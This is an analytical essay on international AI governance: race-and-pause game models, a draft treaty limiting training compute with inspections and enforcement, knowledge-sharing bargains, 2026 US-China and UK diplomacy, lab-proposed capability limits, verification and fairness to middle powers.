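Evenly matched states can stay stuck in a race even if each thinks a catastrophe would be eight times as bad as winning would be good. If they trusted each other, they could stop even if they thought it only twice as bad. When one state is 90% likely to win, the other can raise its own chance from 10% to 33% by racing alone. The risk of catastrophe is about 5% if only the weaker state races, compared with 15% if both do.

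A pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains less of an advantage. If that advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched states can sustain a pause at a cost of 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the technical uncertainty has about the same effect, and it also lowers the cost at which harmony is reached from 8.9 to 2.2. A promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could therefore help, as could good evidence that nobody knows how to build it.

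Leaders' beliefs about the danger matter most. A government that expected a 15% chance of human extinction would surely rate the harm far above 9, and in the model it would then pause whatever its rival did. Neither government has paused, so both probably think the risk is much smaller, if they think about it in these terms at all.

The 15% risk is the model's weakest assumption. Roussel and co-authors base it on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. But the surveys were about the dangers of AI in general, while in the model all the risk comes from racing, since a pause makes superintelligence perfectly safe. With a 5% risk, a pause between evenly matched rivals would hold only at a cost of 2.9 or more.

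Roussel and co-authors argue that governments increasingly fear losing control. They cite the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks, and the network of AI safety institutes that followed. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Much of their evidence about governments predates 2025, when the United States replaced its AI Safety Institute with a Centre for AI Standards and Innovation. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, describes the change as a clear shift from safety towards beating China. The *Qiushi* essay is newer evidence that some people close to China's leadership are worried.

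Outside countries do not appear in the game, so their losses don't affect the outcome. A country that didn't care which side won would want a pause however little harm a catastrophe would do. Roussel and co-authors expect that adding more players would make a pause harder to sustain, which is another argument against middle powers building a joint frontier lab.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

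*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft legal agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers could show that it was safe, which might take decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone.

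The main limit is on the number of calculations used to train a model:

| Calculations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the training on site |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The ban would begin at a hundredth of the level in China's draft export controls. DeepSeek used three times the permitted amount to train its V3 model.

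To enforce the limits, members would have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips to a declared site. A group would count as large if it were more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors could then use cameras, power readings and the chips' own records to check what the chips were doing. The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. Members would interview researchers and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

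Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before AI can automate AI research. After that, limiting training would not be enough, and inspectors would also have to control how people used existing models. The leading American companies may be close to that point, so the draft may already be too weak.

Outside countries would have to accept the same limits and inspections as the leaders, and some would give up more. The Dutch company ASML could not sell a chip-making machine, even to a customer in another member country, unless the United States and China both agreed, so the Netherlands would lose control of its best bargaining asset. Taiwan would declare itself bound by the treaty and admit inspectors, as it already does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it is not a party to it.

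A country that refused to join could expect no AI chips or chip-making equipment from members, and might face sanctions. If members had credible evidence that any country was trying to build superintelligence, they could sabotage, seize or, as a last resort, bomb its AI hardware. Other members would promise not to retaliate. This would turn the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe into something close to law.

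In return, outside countries would be safer from a runaway AI and a dominant superpower. They could keep using today's AI, and the United States and China would pay the regular budget. A country with no frontier lab would give up little by agreeing not to train giant models, but more by letting two foreign governments decide what counts as a violation.

### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

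*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a more modest bargain. A laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology, and the leader shares some of its other discoveries in return. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) supports a similar exchange, in which countries that renounce nuclear weapons get help with nuclear power.

Paying the laggard in money wouldn't work as well. Once the leader was far enough ahead, it could stop paying, and the laggard would be too weak to do anything about it. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise.

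When the prize is large, the deal works only if the gap is moderate, because a laggard close behind would rather try to win and a leader far ahead has no reason to share. China may be too close to the United States for the deal to work, despite its shortage of chips. Washington is also controlling chip exports and cracking down on distillation rather than sharing.

Sharing knowledge about safety would be an easier start. Rendall and colleagues think it would signal that a state wanted to avoid a race. They also think other states would probably adopt a good method for controlling AI if someone gave it to them. The Institute for Law & AI discusses the bolder idea of the leader giving its rival the model itself, since copying software costs almost nothing. But the leader would give away an advantage that cost billions of dollars, and a model with strong hacking skills would be dangerous to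 hand over.

Most outside countries would neither give up nor receive anything under the bargain. Kenya, for example, isn't building frontier AI, so no leader needs to offer it anything to stop. A leader might offer a joint middle-power lab something to stop, but only if the lab became a serious competitor, which would bring its own risks. The bargain also lets the leader go on to build the most powerful AI. Other countries might therefore face a lower risk of accidents but a higher risk of domination.

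*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a wider version, in which an international agency would both monitor frontier AI and help other countries benefit from it. Critics object that states don't agree on the risks and that software is harder to inspect than uranium. In response, the paper argues that such an agency could start small, as the IAEA did. The IAEA's first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it now has 178 member countries.

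### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about slowing down. They held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

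The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific understanding that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". But Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

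Even if both governments keep this promise, it limits how they use AI, not how fast they develop it. Bessent said in the same interview that American labs had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The United States also tightened its chip controls that week. The talks could still help other countries, since a working line of communication might stop an accident from turning into a war. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

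Britain wants to involve more countries. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both leading countries as well as Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, so the compact would give several outside countries a place in the negotiations. So far the compact is a list of principles and does not limit what anyone may build.

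The United Nations is the widest forum. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientific experts to summarise the evidence on AI each year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for all member states. It scheduled the dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can make binding rules, but the panel can give governments without their own experts a trustworthy account of the risks, and the dialogue can give them a place to object to those risks.

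Capri thinks Washington and Beijing both put their own interests ahead of safety, and that China uses the UN partly to promote its own standards and companies. Capri therefore wants middle powers to build well-funded safety institutions and press both countries to cooperate. Such institutions could test models and publish what they find, but they couldn't stop an American or Chinese company from training its next model.

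### Limits proposed by companies

AI companies could also agree on limits themselves. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs set evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

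Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own perplexity figures and an offer to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks and receiving rewards. Such training could make a model much better at hacking without making it much better at predicting text.

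The two companies compete for the same customers, so each has a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts. The exchange is still a better sign than a general appeal for a slowdown, because it concerns a number that others could check. But an agreement among American labs would not bind Chinese ones, and, as in Gan's model, a limit that suits the labs may be too loose for everyone else.

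### Could a country cheat?

A pause is hard to sustain if either side suspects the other of cheating. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 advanced chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Small hidden sites would not matter much at first, since 16 H100 chips would need about two years to reach the banned level of training. They would matter more if secret research reduced the computing power needed for training.

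The draft treaty lets members demand surprise inspections, with access within 24 hours. But every member of its governing council, initially the United States and China, must approve each inspection. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, a power that countries outside the council, such as Brazil, would not have. The veto might matter less than it seems, because a refusal would look suspicious and both governments would also rely on their own spies.

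Stafford and Trager find that their bargain can survive imperfect monitoring. This is more plausible for an agreement that allows some research than for one based on the premise that a single success would be catastrophic. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating a suspected secret project and restarting the race themselves.

### Would a pause keep today's leaders on top?

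By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft treaty's limit. Under the treaty, their owners could keep using them, but a newcomer in India could not train a comparable one. Anyone could still run the open-weight models and make small changes to them, for example to improve their Swahili. A few American companies would keep control of the best closed models.

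This is unfair, but the race isn't helping most countries catch up either. A pause would at least stop the leaders from pulling further ahead, and it would give hospitals time to repair their software and call-centre workers time to find other jobs. But countries would miss out on medicines and economic growth that more capable AI might have brought. Poor countries could lose the most, because they have the most diseases to cure and the most growth to gain. A short pause would still be worthwhile for most outside countries if the danger is anywhere near 15%. A pause of several decades is harder to justify at the lowest estimates of the risk.

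### Who would get a seat?

The draft treaty gives the United States and China a veto over every important decision. They could invite other countries to join debates and might later add some to the council. Ordinary members could suggest amendments, which the council could ignore. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as realistic and argue that a small council can respond faster when the technology changes.

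The council is modeled on the IAEA's board but resembles it only slightly. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), the board reserves 13 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and all the IAEA's members elect another 22. The board can send inspectors but can't punish anyone. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where five countries have vetoes, so the great powers control enforcement there too.

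The most dangerous part of a two-power council for other countries would be enforcement. Suppose the United States sabotaged an Indian data centre that it wrongly believed was training a banned model. India would already have promised not to retaliate. The council would review the attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States could block any finding against itself.

A fairer design could give more countries a say and still keep decisions fast, because it would not need to give 190 countries a veto. Elected members could vote on whether an attack had been justified, and every country could have the right to be warned promptly of an accident. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea are in the best position to demand such terms, because no one could track the world's AI chips without help from their companies. Kenya has no such leverage and would depend on elected seats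 or on other countries being willing to speak for it.
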